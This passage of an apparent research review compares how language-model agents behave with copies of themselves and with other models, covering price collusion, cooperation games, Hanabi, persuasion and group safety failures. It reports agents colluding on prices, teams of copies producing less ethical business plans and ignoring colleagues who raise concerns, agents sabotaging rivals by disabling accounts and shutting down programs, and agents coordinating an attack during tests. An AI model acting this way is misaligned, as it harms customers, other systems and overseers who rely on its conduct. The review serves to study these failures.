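| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
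| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

In same-model markets, Claude firms took 79% of the monopoly gain, Gemini firms 72% and DeepSeek firms 24%. GPT firms took none of it, but they were not competing hard. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level, mostly to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two runs they fell below cost. An evaluator looking only at profits might have mistaken this for healthy competition, even though customers paid more on average than a monopolist would have charged.

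The averages also hide large differences between runs. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive level, and a quarter ended near monopoly profits. Four Gemini runs stayed at 3.00, the price that every Gemini firm set in the first period.

### Who raised prices and who profited

Adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market raised prices substantially. Lee attributes this to the price Gemini firms opened at and when they stopped adjusting it. They always opened at 3.00, compared with 2.50 for Claude and averages of 2.74 for DeepSeek and 1.87 for GPT. Gemini firms then cut their prices for about 30 periods and largely stopped, so the market tended to stay at the price it had reached by then.

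Claude firms also stopped adjusting after about 30 periods, but they started lower. DeepSeek cut its price after 63% of new undercuts in the opening phase, and Claude firms paired with it ended close to DeepSeek's usual price. This explanation fits the price histories, but Lee did not test it by making Gemini open lower. Opening prices alone can't explain the results, since DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average but ended lower in its own markets.

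The firms that kept prices high earned less than those that priced just below them. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek firms charged 1.79. That difference gave DeepSeek firms an index of 0.87 and Gemini firms 0.59. The price gap persisted because, after period 30, Gemini firms immediately cut their own prices in response to only 22% of new undercuts.

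Across the six two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order in the market with all four models, but Claude's published average in that market (0.16) is slightly higher than DeepSeek's (0.12).

Earning less than a rival is not the same as making a bad choice of model. The same results, rearranged, show what two firms earned with each model when the other two firms' model stayed the same:

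| Model of the other two firms | Own model: Gemini | Own model: Claude | Own model: DeepSeek | Own model: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Claude | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.39 | −0.32 |
| DeepSeek | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.24 | −0.48 |
| GPT | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.15 |

Gemini was the most profitable choice against Claude, DeepSeek or GPT, even though its Claude and DeepSeek rivals earned more than it did. Raising prices helped the rivals most, but it also helped the firms that raised them. This weakens Lee's suggestion that a regulator looking for the firm that led prices up would find the one that gained least. However, the comparison changes two firms at a time, because no market had one firm facing three copies of another model.

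A same-model market could not have revealed any of this, because each model faces only its own copies there.

### Why markets with GPT did not settle

Markets with two GPT firms settled in only 6 of 60 runs, whatever the other model was. Mixing models did not in itself keep markets from settling. Without GPT, 50 of 60 runs with two models settled, almost the same as the 52 of 60 for the same-model markets of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

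According to Lee, GPT's written plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near its rivals' prices and adjust when the gap grew too large. GPT firms therefore kept moving slightly towards the other firms' prices. The other firms treated these moves as market signals and responded, which gave the GPT firms a new gap to close.

The measure overstates how far the instability spread from GPT firms to their rivals. A market counts as unsettled if any firm keeps changing its price, so two GPT firms could make a market unsettled even if their rivals' prices never moved. Still, the same-model runs were a good guide to whether mixed markets would settle. None of the 20 GPT-only runs settled, so an evaluator could reasonably have expected trouble in mixed markets too.

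### Why the average hardly changed

The average index was 0.31 across mixed markets and 0.40 across same-model markets, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). This pooled comparison combines effects in opposite directions. Relative to the same-model averages, the index was 0.16 higher when Gemini was mixed with Claude and 0.25 higher when it was mixed with DeepSeek, but 0.36 lower when Claude was mixed with GPT and 0.38 lower in markets with all four models.

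The evidence for each separate effect is weaker than it may appear from the table. In Lee's main test, no effect remained significant after correction for seven comparisons. The drop with all four models narrowly remained significant in a second test. Results also varied between the two days of data collection. Markets with Gemini and GPT averaged 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second.

Averaging the same-model scores of a mixed market's members gives a prediction for that market. These predictions correctly identify Gemini with Claude as the most collusive mixture and GPT with DeepSeek as the least, but they are off by 0.22 on average, nearly a quarter of the distance between competition and monopoly. The largest error is for the market with all four models, where the predicted index was 0.40 and the actual index was 0.02. That mixture is also the most like an open market in which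 every seller chooses its model independently.

### A market in which mixing mattered less

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found little difference between same-model and mixed markets in a game where firms choose quantities instead of prices. Two firms each decide how much of two products to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. The firms can avoid competing by dividing the market so that each specialises in one product.

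The researchers rated each run from 0 (no sign of such a division) to 4 (severe). They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 15 runs for each combination under each of three sets of rules. The first had no restrictions, the second added a written ban on collusion to the prompts, and the third used an automated system of warnings, fines and suspensions.

| Models | No restrictions | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
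|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Grok | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT and GPT | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini and Gemini | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Without restrictions, the same-model markets had an average rating of 2.98 and the mixed ones 3.22. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that using models from different providers does not reliably disrupt collusion. GPT paired with Gemini scored higher than either model paired with its own copy, but this is one pair out of three and could partly reflect chance. The rating also does not show which firm profited, so it could miss the kind of unequal division that Lee found.

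Enforced penalties lowered the rating in all six combinations, so their effect carried over well to mixed markets. The written ban had inconsistent effects even in same-model markets, lowering Grok's rating by 0.80 and raising GPT's by 0.67. A same-model test may therefore predict the effect of a strong rule better than it predicts the level of collusion, though three pairs of models are not enough to establish this.

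### Differences other than the model

Competing firms are also likely to give their agents different goals and information. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied both without changing the base model. They ran the pricing game with two firms, mainly using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods.

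When both agents were patient and could see each other's past prices, the average price was 1.80, or 22% above the competitive price of 1.47. The monopoly price would have been about 31% above the competitive price. Prices fell when one agent's instructions or information changed, even though both agents still ran on the same model. They were 10% above the competitive price when that agent was told to care only about immediate profit, and 7% above it when the agent was patient but couldn't see its rival's past prices.

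Economic theory predicts the direction of these changes. Suppose a firm earns C per period while both firms keep prices high, D in the period when it undercuts its rival, and N in every period after competition returns. It values each period's profit at δ times that of the period before. If undercutting ends the high prices for good, keeping them high pays when:

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

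With profits of C = 10, D = 14 and N = 6, δ must be at least 0.5 for both firms. If undercutting is detected with probability q, the condition becomes:

δ ≥ (D − C)/[D − C + q(C − N)]

At q = 0.5, the minimum δ in the example rises to about 0.67. Poor information therefore makes high prices harder to sustain.

The theory does not account for which model runs each firm. It also predicts a complete return to competition when one firm has δ = 0, as the impatient agent did. The remaining 10% shows that the theory is only a rough guide to the agents' behaviour.

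Keppo and colleagues tested one mixture of models. When the 32-billion-parameter agent faced a 14-billion-parameter one, prices stayed 21% above the competitive level, although they took 458 periods to converge instead of 195. The two models came from the same family and had much the same training, so the result is weak evidence about models from different providers. A patient agent playing against a much simpler learning program did not converge within 1,000 periods.

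A smaller check with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition, shows why the choice of measure matters. Two patient, fully informed agents set prices 57% above the competitive level, while the markup was 36% when one agent was impatient and 42% when one had less data. Keppo and colleagues treat this as further evidence that differences between agents weaken collusion, but a 57% markup puts the price at 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92.

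If both firms charged the average price in each condition, the collusion index would be about 0.14 for the matched agents, 0.96 with unequal patience and 0.83 with unequal data. The differences between agents lowered prices, which helped customers, but also brought the firms closer to the most profitable price.

Prompts alone can produce the leader-follower pattern that Lee found between models. Fish and colleagues gave one GPT-4 agent a prompt that stressed long-run profit and the other a prompt that mentioned the extra sales from undercutting. The first agent charged more than the second and earned less. It also charged less than it did against an agent with the same prompt.

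How an agent receives information also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that saw full price histories and set a price every period with agents that worked from summaries and updated their pricing plans only every 25 or 50 periods. In markets of identical agents, those with full histories sustained high prices, while those with summaries moved close to the competitive level. Hiding rivals' prices and summarising the history had the largest separate effects. When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw full histories with one that could not see its rival's prices, the first sometimes set a high price and the second learned to stay just below it.

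These results make it risky to attribute a difference between two real markets to their models. Lee could attribute differences to the models because everyone had the same prompt and information, so the study does not show what would happen if each provider's customers also used different prompts and data.

### How far the results reach

Lee's rankings apply to the cheapest models with minimal reasoning and may not hold for stronger models from the same companies. GPT-5 nano took none of the monopoly gain, whereas GPT-5.2 set to high reasoning took 43% in the test by Fish and colleagues. That test also had two firms instead of four and used a different prompt, so reasoning is only one possible explanation for the difference.

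The main pricing experiments use simple markets in which all firms have the same costs and equally good products, demand does not change, and no new competitors enter. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed above the competitive level when demand fluctuated or one product was better, but they tested this only with agents on the same model. Lee expects the ranking of particular models to go out of date but the general pattern to last, with one model setting the price level and others profiting from it. This is still a hypothesis, since the evidence comes from only four models and one kind of market.

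## Whether cooperation and persuasion survive a change of partners

In Lee's pricing markets, averaging the same-model results was a poor guide to the mixed markets. The same check is possible for cooperation. Suppose k of a group's n agents run on model A and the rest on model B. If every agent behaves as it does among its copies, and the group's score is just the average of what its members do, then:

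predicted score = [k × A's same-model score + (n − k) × B's same-model score] / n

If a mixed group scores close to this prediction, its score falls between those of the same-model groups. The prediction can fail because agents treat other models differently from copies of themselves, or because the outcome depends on the particular combination of choices the agents make.

### Why copies may coordinate well

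Copies of a language model learned from the same data, so they are likely to find the same choices obvious, just as two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to the main railway station. Copies may also be able to reason about each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. An agent that knows it is playing a copy can reason that the copy will make the same decision, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

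Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that their partners were running the same model, then had them play single-round games without communicating. The benchmark was a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Copies scored 0 if they matched the least rewarding symmetric equilibrium, 1 if they reached the best joint outcome, and −1 if they reached the worst.

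In two-player games, copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best outcome in five of the seven types of game, and copies of GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. The other 11 models, all smaller and open, generally beat the benchmark in games that reward matching choices. But several scored below −0.5 in games that reward different choices, where shared habits make copies collide. If two copies each choose option A with probability p and otherwise choose B, the chance that they differ is:

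p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This chance of success is never more than one-half, and it falls to zero if both copies always make the same choice. Two models that always made opposite choices would succeed every time. GPT-5.6 Luna still scored at least 0.86 in these games, so its copies probably based their choices on something that differed between them, perhaps their positions as Player 1 and Player 2.

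Coordination was much weaker in larger groups. When four to six copies of an open model formed two teams and chose among three actions, most scores fell below the benchmark. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of these games because of the cost. They also didn't test pairs of different models. They told every model that its partner was a copy, so the scores don't show how much that knowledge helped.

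*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) varied what models believed about their partners. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 played 20 rounds of a game in which each received 10 points a round and could put any of them into a shared pool, which grew by 60% before the players split it. In some games, the researchers falsely told each model that it was playing against itself. When both models were told to prioritise collective welfare, this false claim lowered GPT-4o's contribution by 2.3 points a round. When GPT-4o was told to prioritise collective welfare and Sonnet to maximise its own payoff, it raised Sonnet's contribution by 3.9 points a round. With reworded prompts and no request for reasoning, the changes were only −0.5 and −0.3 respectively. A model's belief that it faces a copy can therefore change how it plays, but the effect depends heavily on the prompt.

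### Hanabi with copies and with strangers

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, encountered the problem of unfamiliar partners before it arose with language models. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull a lever and win only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together, known as self-play, settle on one of the 1-point levers and win every time. But strangers can't know which of the nine to choose, and if they pick one of them at random, they match one time in nine. They would do better to pull the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, but agents trained in self-play never learn to do that.

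Hu and colleagues found the same weakness in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards in order for up to 25 points. Agents that train together can invent private codes. One agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but a separately trained partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

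The researchers' remedy, other-play, shuffles the colours differently for each player during training, so that agents cannot give any colour a secret meaning. They also trained agents to predict which of their cards were playable. For each method, they trained 12 agents with different network designs and random starting points.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
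|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods score almost the same in self-play, but with separately trained partners, the best outscores the worst by nearly 20 points. Changing partners can even reverse which of two methods scores higher. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports self-play scores of 23.98 for other-play and 20.52 for a newer method that avoids conventions. With separately trained agents, other-play fell to 17.36, while the newer method scored 20.41.

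The unfamiliar partners in these tests were trained with the same method, so they differed less than agents from another developer would. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this matters by writing several versions of other-play for Yokai, a different cooperative game. Separately trained agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another. Differences in coding therefore had little effect, at least among the 11 versions kept because they performed well enough in self-play. All of them used the same underlying learning algorithm, so the result does not cover partners that learned in a different way.

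Different language models may have more in common than separately trained Hanabi agents do, because they all learn from large amounts of human writing. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models in Hanabi, mostly in teams of copies. The best averaged roughly 15 to 18 points, well below the specialist programs. In a cross-play test, one Grok 3 Mini agent played with one to four o4-mini agents. All-Grok teams averaged 14.9 points and all-o4-mini teams 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. In teams of five, the single Grok agent raised the score by about 1.7 points.

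This result is very different from the drop from 24 points to 2.5, but it comes from one pair of models with one style of prompt, and no team had more than one Grok agent. Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Individual skill could also explain the result, because an agent that keeps better notes might improve the team without coordinating any better. The agents had to keep their own notes on what each player knew, and o4-mini was worse at this than Grok. Compared with games in which the software supplied the deductions, o4-mini lost 3.7 points and Grok lost 2.1.

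The design of *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) could separate maze-solving skill from coordination. A model first solves mazes alone with a complete map, then alone with the information split between two maps. It then works with a copy of itself, and finally with a different model.

### A defector among cooperators

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to contribute to a pool. The pool grows by 60% and is then split equally among them. An agent gets back only 0.32 of each token it contributes, so it earns most by contributing nothing, although the group earns most if everyone contributes everything. The researchers count an agent as cooperating if it contributes any tokens.

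Copies of Qwen Plus never cooperated when they had no manager and could not communicate. Among four cooperative models, Qwen cooperated in every round and paid in 19 tokens on average. But the agents in those mixed groups could also send messages and elect a manager with the power to punish and reward. Other conditions help to separate these influences:

| Qwen's partners | Messages | Manager | How often Qwen cooperated |
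|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies | No | No | 0% |
| Four copies | Yes | No | 62% |
| Four copies | Yes | Yes | 56–76% |
| Four copies of Claude | Yes | No | At least 97.5% |
| Four different cooperative models | Yes | Elected | 100% |

The 97.5% follows from the group's overall rate of 99.5%, since Qwen made only a fifth of the decisions. Messages made a large difference even among copies of the same model, while adding a manager did not clearly help. Four Claude agents were enough to keep Qwen cooperating without a manager.

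Seyedin and colleagues conclude that cooperative partners can contain one defector but not two. The second defector is Grok, which rarely cooperated with copies of itself when agents could not exchange messages. The study's results for groups without a manager do not fully support that conclusion. The predictions below average the models' results from same-model groups, also with messages and no manager.

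| Group without a manager | Predicted cooperation (%) | Actual cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude agents and one Qwen | 92.4 | 99.5 |
| All models except Qwen | 97.6 | 99.5 |
| All except Gemini | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| All except DeepSeek | 90.0 | 86.5 |
| All except Grok | 91.0 | 85.5 |
| All except GPT-4o | 90.0 | 84.0 |
| All except Claude | 90.0 | 80.5 |

The group without Grok had only one defector, but its cooperation rate was 85.5%, compared with 99% under an elected manager. If the other four models cooperated in every round, Qwen cooperated in only 27.5% of rounds. The cooperation rate may depend on which models are the cooperators as well as on how many defectors they face.

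Each mixed group had only two runs, so the smaller differences could be chance. The same-model results are noisy too. Without messages or a manager, Gemini's copies cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another.

A change of manager also affected Qwen. When Claude, Grok or GPT-4o replaced the Qwen manager in a group of five, the other four Qwen agents cooperated 91% to 95% of the time, well above the rate in all-Qwen groups with a manager. Seyedin and colleagues record no punishments or rewards in these runs, so the managers may have influenced Qwen through their messages or their own contributions.

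Unlike Long and Teplica, Seyedin and colleagues found that telling agents which models they were playing with changed nothing. But the groups in that test already cooperated in at least 99% of cases, which left little room for an effect.

### A target with no margin for error

A mixed group's result can differ from the average of its members' results in single-model groups, even when agents barely respond to their partners. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, the players risk losing everything they kept. An equal split requires 20 units from each player, or 2 per round.

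Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed exactly 2 in almost every round, so groups of its copies always reached the target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and then nothing, and groups of its copies reached the target in only 2% of games. The formula predicts that five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent would succeed in about 84% of games, but they succeeded in 11 of 30 (37%). If each agent contributes its model's usual amount, the pool ends at 5 × 20 + 18 = 118, which is 2 units short. Interpolating between the two models gives this total correctly but overestimates the success rate, because a group that falls slightly short still fails.

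The threshold can also work in a group's favour. Five Qwen agents contribute about 90 units and need another 30 to reach it. Grok 4.20 typically contributed 35 or more, so groups with one Qwen agent replaced by Grok succeeded in most games, although the formula predicts success in only about 18%.

Huynh and colleagues also tested every model with the same five scripted partners, which either all gave nothing or all gave 4, always. The model's best choice in both cases is to contribute nothing, since the target is either out of reach or certain to be met without its help. The table shows average contributions per game.

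| Model | With copies | With five who give nothing | With five who always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

When playing with copies of themselves, the first four models look nearly identical. With scripted partners, GPT-5.6 Luna contributes least when others are generous, while Qwen gives more to a group that gives nothing. Some early contributions are reasonable, because the models didn't know that their partners were following a script. But Qwen and Grok kept contributing after the result was settled, when no belief about their partners could justify it. The models had to add up the pool themselves, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of this.

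Self-play can also make a fixed habit look like good judgement. Four of the five models contributed about as much as usual even when missing the target carried no risk. Telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered nearly eliminated these contributions from Claude and Gemini, but not from Grok.

### Which models spread through a population

If users copy whichever model earned someone else the most, the mix of models will change. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using the payoffs from their mixed games. When all six members of a population played in one group, imitation favoured Qwen. Everyone in a group benefits equally from the pool, so whoever contributes least earns most. When the risk of losing everything was 90%, groups selected by imitation reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random.

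In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. A Qwen agent could still earn more than the rest of its group, but it often caused the group to fail, while agents in all-Gemini groups kept their savings. The most successful model therefore depended on how many agents were competing, which can't be determined from self-play scores.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that imitation led larger groups to selfish behaviour and poor collective results. Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups, whereas Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population but kept six players in each group, so the two findings do not contradict each other. The agents in the Willis study also followed strategies that language models had written in advance as code, in response to instructions to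 be either selfish or collective.

### Who persuades whom

Persuasion depends more directly on the pairing, because one agent has to respond to what another has written. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, tested seven open models on three tasks: detecting sarcasm, answering yes-or-no common-sense questions, and judging whether a statement was positive or negative.

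Two agents first answered independently and gave a short explanation. If they disagreed, one of them, the listener, saw the other's answer and explanation and decided again. The researchers repeated each step ten times to estimate how much the listener's probability of giving the other agent's answer had risen. A score of 0 means no influence and 1 means a complete switch. The table compares how far four of the models moved towards a copy and, on average, towards the other three:

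| Listener | Sarcasm: copy | Sarcasm: others | Questions: copy | Questions: others | Sentiment: copy | Sentiment: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Llama 70B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Testing each model only with copies of itself would make GPT-OSS look far easier to persuade, and Llama harder to persuade, than they are. On sarcasm, GPT-OSS scored 0.67 and Llama 0.51 when each was paired with a copy, but GPT-OSS scored only 0.11 and Llama 0.58 when they were paired with each other. Averaging the same-model scores doesn't correct this.

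Part of the difference could come from the texts, because copies can disagree only where the model's answers vary, while different models can also disagree where each answers consistently. But even on texts where both models' answers varied, GPT-OSS scored between 0.14 and 0.21 with the other models on sarcasm, still far below its 0.67 with a copy.

Persuasion depended more on the listener than on the speaker. The standard deviation of average scores was 0.19 across listeners and 0.10 across speakers. Confidence did little to prevent persuasion. Gemma gave nearly the same answers every time when working alone, but it was the easiest model to persuade. Listeners sometimes became more committed to their original answer instead, as Qwen often did after hearing from Llama.

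Same-model tests also gave a misleading picture of how model size affects persuasion. Larger models were more persuasive overall, mostly because they were good at persuading their own copies. When large and small models from the same family were paired, the small Gemma and Llama models were at least as persuasive as the large ones.

How the prompt presents the disagreement can matter as much as the partner. Qwen's score when listening to Llama on sarcasm rose from 0.13 to 0.76 when the prompt left out Qwen's own earlier answer and explanation. The quality of the explanations also seems to matter. GPT-OSS's explanations averaged 23 words and Llama's 7, and both models gave more weight to GPT-OSS's. This held even when the researchers swapped the explanations so that each agent saw the other's as its own. These results concern a single exchange between compressed versions of open models, so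 they may not hold for longer debates or for the largest commercial models.

### When the average is a reasonable guess

Averaging same-model results works best when each agent adds its own work to a shared total and behaves much the same with any partner. The Hanabi teams of Grok and o4-mini may be an example. Groups combining Gemini with Qwen are another example in their contributions, but not in their success rates. The average is less reliable when agents influence one another, because the error can go in either direction. Four Claude agents made Qwen more cooperative than it was among copies of itself, while a more varied group apparently made it less cooperative.

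The average is least useful when success depends on a threshold or a private code. In those cases, five good partners may fail because of one small difference. Even an evaluator who knows exactly how each model behaves among its copies must also work out how those behaviours interact.

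## Whether different models avoid shared failures

Safety researchers often run groups of copies to find out what can go wrong, with no intention of ranking models or methods. If the agents cheat or sabotage each other, the test has proved that such a failure can happen. Estimating how often it will happen is harder, because that depends on which groups people deploy. Suppose that a share w of deployed groups have a given composition, and that groups of that kind fail with probability f. Then:

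overall failure rate = sum over all compositions of w × f

A test on copies of one model estimates the failure rate f for one composition. If it finds failures, the overall failure rate must be above zero, provided that someone deploys similar groups on similar tasks. The values of f for mixed groups remain unknown, and the cooperation games suggest that averaging same-model results can predict them poorly.

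### A claim about what can happen

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes only the first kind of claim. The researchers deliberately used the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, for both a single agent and teams of agents, and compared them on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. Ten tasks called for a business plan from a consultancy, and two for a program from a software team.

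On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically, which scored 0.8 and 0.35. In the transcripts, agents with narrow jobs tended to ignore ethics, and some stopped emailing colleagues who raised concerns. An AI grader scored the business plans for ethics, but human raters who read 74 of the plans also found the teams' plans less ethical.

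Shen and colleagues claim only that in some realistic cases, a single agent follows its developer's rules and an organisation of copies does not. Their results with other models varied too much to support a broader claim. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks but stayed at 0.14 on a news recommendation task. They found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. A team that mixed these models might include an agent that restrains the others, but the others might also stop emailing it.

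### Groups of Claudes

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several failures among agents that all ran on Claude models. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 30 agents on the same model started at the same time. Eighteen of them created branches (separate lines of work in the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

A same-model test is most likely to overstate this sort of failure. With 18 identical names, 153 of the 435 possible pairs of agents clash, or 35%. Suppose instead that the 30 agents were split equally among three models, and that 60% of each model's copies chose the same name, with a different name for each model. Six agents would then share each name, and only 45 pairs, or 10%, would clash over those names. But if the most common name were the same for all three models, 18 agents would still share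 it, and mixing the models would change nothing.

Identical choices did more damage when agents had to share a system with limited bandwidth. The agents flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

Shared habits can also help copies of a model work together, so a same-model test may understate the risk in mixed teams. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game for 12 hours, agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their code accepted into the project, largely by keeping to their own files. Agents on Sonnet 5 also did, even though they edited each other's files. Either habit works if every agent follows it. In a mixed team, agents that expect to control their own files could clash with agents that rewrite them, much as separately trained Hanabi players misread each other's hints.

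Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a pricing game, where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny using a public list. This shows that such agents can collude, but Anthropic gives no failure rate. The mixed pricing markets described earlier ranged from near competition to near monopoly.

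Two other experiments did measure rates. In one, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the better one. Each model took part in 400 discussions. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models 17% to 36%. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right. These are good estimates of how each model performs in a group of its own copies, but the large gap between models makes it hard to guess how a mixed group would do.

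In the other experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon began to sabotage each other, for example by disabling accounts and running scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

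Incompatible instructions caused this conflict, and using different models would not remove them. Mixing models could also make a truce less likely than the Mythos 5 result suggests. Every agent had to agree to a truce, so a single Sonnet 4.6 agent might have prevented two Mythos 5 agents from reaching one.

Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and presumably "won't all be Claudes". It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

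### Whether variety prevents convergence

In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether mixing models solves the problem. They define homogenization as agents becoming more alike as they interact, and they measure it in three ways, using the scores agents give over several rounds. Conformity means the variance of the agents' scores falls from one round to the next. Polarization means the average score moves closer to one end of the scale. Inertia means the average changes less than it did in the round before.

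An invented panel of four agents, scoring from 1 to 5, shows all three:

| Round | Scores | Variance | Average | Distance from nearer end of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.25 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.19 | 4.25 | 0.75 |

The variance falls and the average approaches 5, moving first by 0.5 and then by 0.25. A panel that corrected its mistakes and settled on the right answer could produce the same numbers, so these measures alone do not indicate harm. Ganesh and colleagues therefore looked for harmful consequences in three applications, each with five rounds of interaction and ten repeats.

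In the coding test, one agent wrote programs from 280 prompts designed to invite security flaws. Four reviewers scored each program and suggested changes. This reduced the overall rate of flaws by up to half, but certain flaws became more common among the programs the reviewers considered fit to use. Several of the same flaws increased with different models.

The hiring test used 8,000 résumés containing hints about each candidate's gender and ethnicity. For two rounds, the researchers instructed one of the four evaluators to favour candidates according to stereotypes. The other evaluators also became biased and stayed biased after the researchers withdrew the instructions.

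In the peer review test, three reviewer agents discussed 1,950 conference papers with an author agent and an agent that summarised the discussion. Average scores for different research areas moved further apart over the rounds. Papers in some areas may have been better, so the wider gap is weaker evidence of harm than the flaws and biases in the other two tests.

All three measures of homogenization appeared in 23 set-ups that used one model and in 16 that mixed models. The harmful consequences also persisted in the mixed groups. However, most of these groups did not mix models among the agents whose scores the researchers measured:

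| Test | Mixed set-ups | What differed | Models among the scoring agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6 | The programmer's model and the reviewers' model | 1 |
| Hiring | 4 | Each evaluator's model | 4 |
| Peer review | 6 | The models of the author, the summariser and the reviewers | 1 |

In 12 of the 16 mixed set-ups, the agents that conformed with one another were copies of the same model. Only the hiring test shows different models converging with one another. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that mixing models offers no noticeable benefit. Their results are good evidence that mixing models does not reliably prevent these failures, but weaker evidence that it does not affect their severity.

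### How often different models make the same mistake

Whether models share mistakes matters most when one model checks another. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson discusses a 2026 case in which OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests coordinated an attack on Hugging Face. He argues that when one copy of a model misbehaves, others are likely to follow, so a monitor should run on a different model, ideally one from another family.

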